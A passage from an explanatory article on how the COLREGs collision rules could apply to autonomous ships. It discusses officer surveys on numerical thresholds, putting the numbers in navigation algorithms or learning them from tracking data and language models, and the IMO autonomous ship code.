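|---|---|---|---|
| 2(b), departing from the rules | closest approach of 0.5 nautical miles, 6 minutes away | 79.8% | 15.2% |
| 7(a), risk of collision | the same two numbers | 90.6% | 8.5% |
| 8(a), good seamanship | "not making a nautical error" | 84.8% | 9.4% |
| 8(b), readily apparent turn | at least 15° | 93.3% | 5.8% |
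| 8(d), safe distance | at least 0.5 nautical miles | 87.9% | 8.5% |
| 16, early action | act at 2 nautical miles in open water, 1 in restricted water | 83.4% | 12.6% |
| 17(a)(ii), action by the ship that should hold its course | closest approach of 0.5 nautical miles, 6 minutes away | 83.4% | 13.0% |

Many officers said they opposed any numbers, because speed, weather, traffic and type of ship all matter. One comment was that passing half a mile from a sailing boat is very different from passing that close to a fully loaded supertanker. Officers with more experience were slightly more open to changing the rules.

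The survey is good evidence that officers disliked these amendments, but weaker evidence against using numbers in general, because some of the proposed numbers were poor. The same half mile and six minutes define both when a risk of collision exists and when a ship may depart from the rules. If governments adopted both amendments, a ship's normal duties would begin at the moment it could abandon them. The two miles for early action came from a guideline by the Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers. As Porathe quotes it, the guideline recommends *passing* two miles from other ships in the open sea. A ship that waited until it was two miles away to act could hardly pass at that distance. The researchers also recruited officers through professional networks and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the profession.

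Miyoshi and colleagues found more support when they asked about numbers in general, without proposing specific values. They questioned 130 pilots, captains and navigation officers, mostly from two shipping companies and a pilots' association.

| Question about autonomous ships | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does "in ample time" in Rule 8 need a numerical standard? | 43.8% | 56.2% |
| Should they have to show seamanship? | 73.8% | 26.2% |
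| May they ignore the rules to avoid a collision in a critical situation? | 53.1% | 46.9% |

Those who wanted a number for "ample time" suggested distances such as 6, 8 and 12 miles, and nobody suggested 2 miles or less. Two ships closing at 30 knots have 12 minutes at 6 miles and 24 minutes at 12 miles, so even the supporters of a number would have trouble agreeing on one.

The other two answers conflict for some respondents. Ninety-six people wanted autonomous ships to show seamanship, but only 69 would let them ignore the rules in a critical situation, so at least 27 wanted seamanship without that freedom. A ship that could never depart from the rules would sometimes fail the duty in Rule 2(b). Of the 61 who opposed departures, 59% said that autonomous ships can respond only to situations they have experienced before. Others worried that crews could not predict what a ship would do once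 it stopped following the rules.

In the survey, 48.5% of respondents recognised that the COLREGs already contain the principle of avoiding a collision "regardless of regulations" in critical situations. This surprised the researchers, who regard the principle as a general statement of Rule 2(b). However, their wording is broader than the rule, which may explain some of the answers.

Another objection to numbers is that the COLREGs apply to small boats as well as large ships. The Supreme Court insisted that all vessels must be able to follow the rules whatever their technology, according to *"EVER SMART" collision with "ALEXANDRA 1"* by Quadrant Chambers, whose barristers won the appeal. A sailor with a hand compass can tell that a ship's bearing is steady but can't measure half a mile at night. Numbers that applied only to autonomous ships would avoid this problem. About a quarter of Hannaford's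 officers (25.6%) accepted such a proposal, for speed limits that depend on location.

### Keeping the law general and the algorithms precise

Porathe proposes leaving the COLREGs general, so that courts can interpret them, and putting the numbers in the collision-avoidance program. A designer could study ship-tracking data from the ship's intended sailing area, find the zone that officers normally keep clear around each vessel, and use it to estimate when an action counts as "early". The zone is usually larger on the open sea than in narrow waters or ports, and varies with traffic. The ship could therefore use different thresholds in a Norwegian fjord and in the Atlantic without a change in the law.

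It is probably the most practical of these proposals, but Porathe's examples show a problem with the data. An officer on a 30-knot-plus ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told him the crew kept out of everyone's way because the ship was so fast and manoeuvrable. Ferries between Helsingborg and Helsingør also usually keep clear of other ships. Under the COLREGs, a ferry with another ship crossing from port should normally hold its course. A program that learned from these tracks would pick up a local habit that regular crews understand, but the captain of a visiting ship might expect the ferry to follow the rules.

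A program can also be hard to predict if it acts too early. Porathe imagines one that tracks every ship over a long range and detects a possible close encounter several hours before a human officer would. If it turned then, nearby officers might see no reason for the manoeuvre. A turn that reduces the calculated risk can still be bad seamanship if it confuses the people who have to respond to it.

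### Learning seamanship from examples

Officers learn good seamanship largely from examples, so a program might learn it the same way, without a definition. Porathe suggests that a program could keep learning throughout its working life, as a junior officer does. He doubts that the IMO would accept a program that had no certificate and did not behave in a precisely predetermined way. A regulator could certify a fixed version and test each update, but then the program would not learn from an incident until the next update.

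Ship-tracking data also records ships' movements but not their crews' precautions. The *Ever Smart*'s worst fault was its poor lookout, yet for most of the 23 minutes its track could have looked like that of a well-run ship holding its course. A program trained on thousands of such tracks would learn from many good outcomes without being able to distinguish careful crews from lucky ones. Training it on bridge recordings, accident reports and officers' explanations would help, but these are far scarcer than tracks.

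Language models offer another way to use examples. They can suggest an action from the wording of a standard and a written description of the situation, without a formula for "the ordinary practice of seamen". Their delay of several seconds per decision also matters less at sea than on the road, since a ship at 18 knots covers only about 9 metres a second. But Lin and colleagues' driving tests showed that giving a model the written rules does little to make its choices safer. A model that can explain Rule 2 well may still steer badly, so its actions would need a separate check for collisions and for compliance with the duties that engineers can formalise.

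Testing its seamanship would be difficult too. A tester could give the model the facts of decided cases and compare its answers with the courts', but the model may have read the judgments during training. The correct answer can also change, as it did for the *Alexandra 1* in February 2021, from good seamanship to the crossing rule.

### Keeping clear of crewed ships

A simpler rule would make autonomous ships keep clear of all crewed ships. Miyoshi and colleagues discuss this for fog, when an autonomous ship may detect a vessel whose crew cannot see it. They point out that the rule would fit a principle they find in the COLREGs, that the ship best able to avoid a collision should do so. The COLREGs already treat wing-in-ground craft, which fly just above the water, this way. Under such a rule, a crew would not have to guess whether the program had classified the encounter as they had.

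But the crewed ship would then have to hold its course for the autonomous one, which could be difficult if it also needed to avoid a third ship. The proposal also doesn't specify how much distance counts as "clear" or what two autonomous ships should do when they meet. In a crowded strait, a program that had to avoid every other ship might find no path.

Crews would also have to know which ships were autonomous. In the Kobe University survey by Miyoshi and colleagues, 96% of respondents wanted these ships to broadcast a signal. Among the officers in Hannaford's study, 72% preferred a rule that would give these ships a special light, and 50.2% supported separate traffic lanes. But 81.5% of the Kobe respondents thought autonomous ships should count as ordinary power-driven vessels, which suggests that most wanted to recognise them without changing who gives way.

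### What the 2026 ship code requires

The IMO's code for autonomous ships keeps the law general and puts a human master in charge. Its navigation chapter requires ships to comply with the COLREGs, including Rule 2, and to take "timely" action to avoid collisions, but gives no numbers. The action must be based on a risk assessment and should not create another situation that poses an "intolerable risk" to the ship, others or the marine environment. The code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, a definition that gives programmers no way to calculate it.

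At least for now, the code therefore treats automated navigation as compatible with Rule 2 and does not require numbers to be added to the COLREGs first.

The master can supply judgement that the program lacks, but may get no warning when that judgement is needed. Under the code, the navigation system should alert the master if circumstances require a departure from the voyage plan. A blocked channel or a storm could trigger such an alert. In the fishing boat example, however, nothing would trigger an alert if the system could not tell waving from mending a net. The master would have to be watching the camera, and the *Ever Smart* collision shows that people do not always keep watch, even on board.
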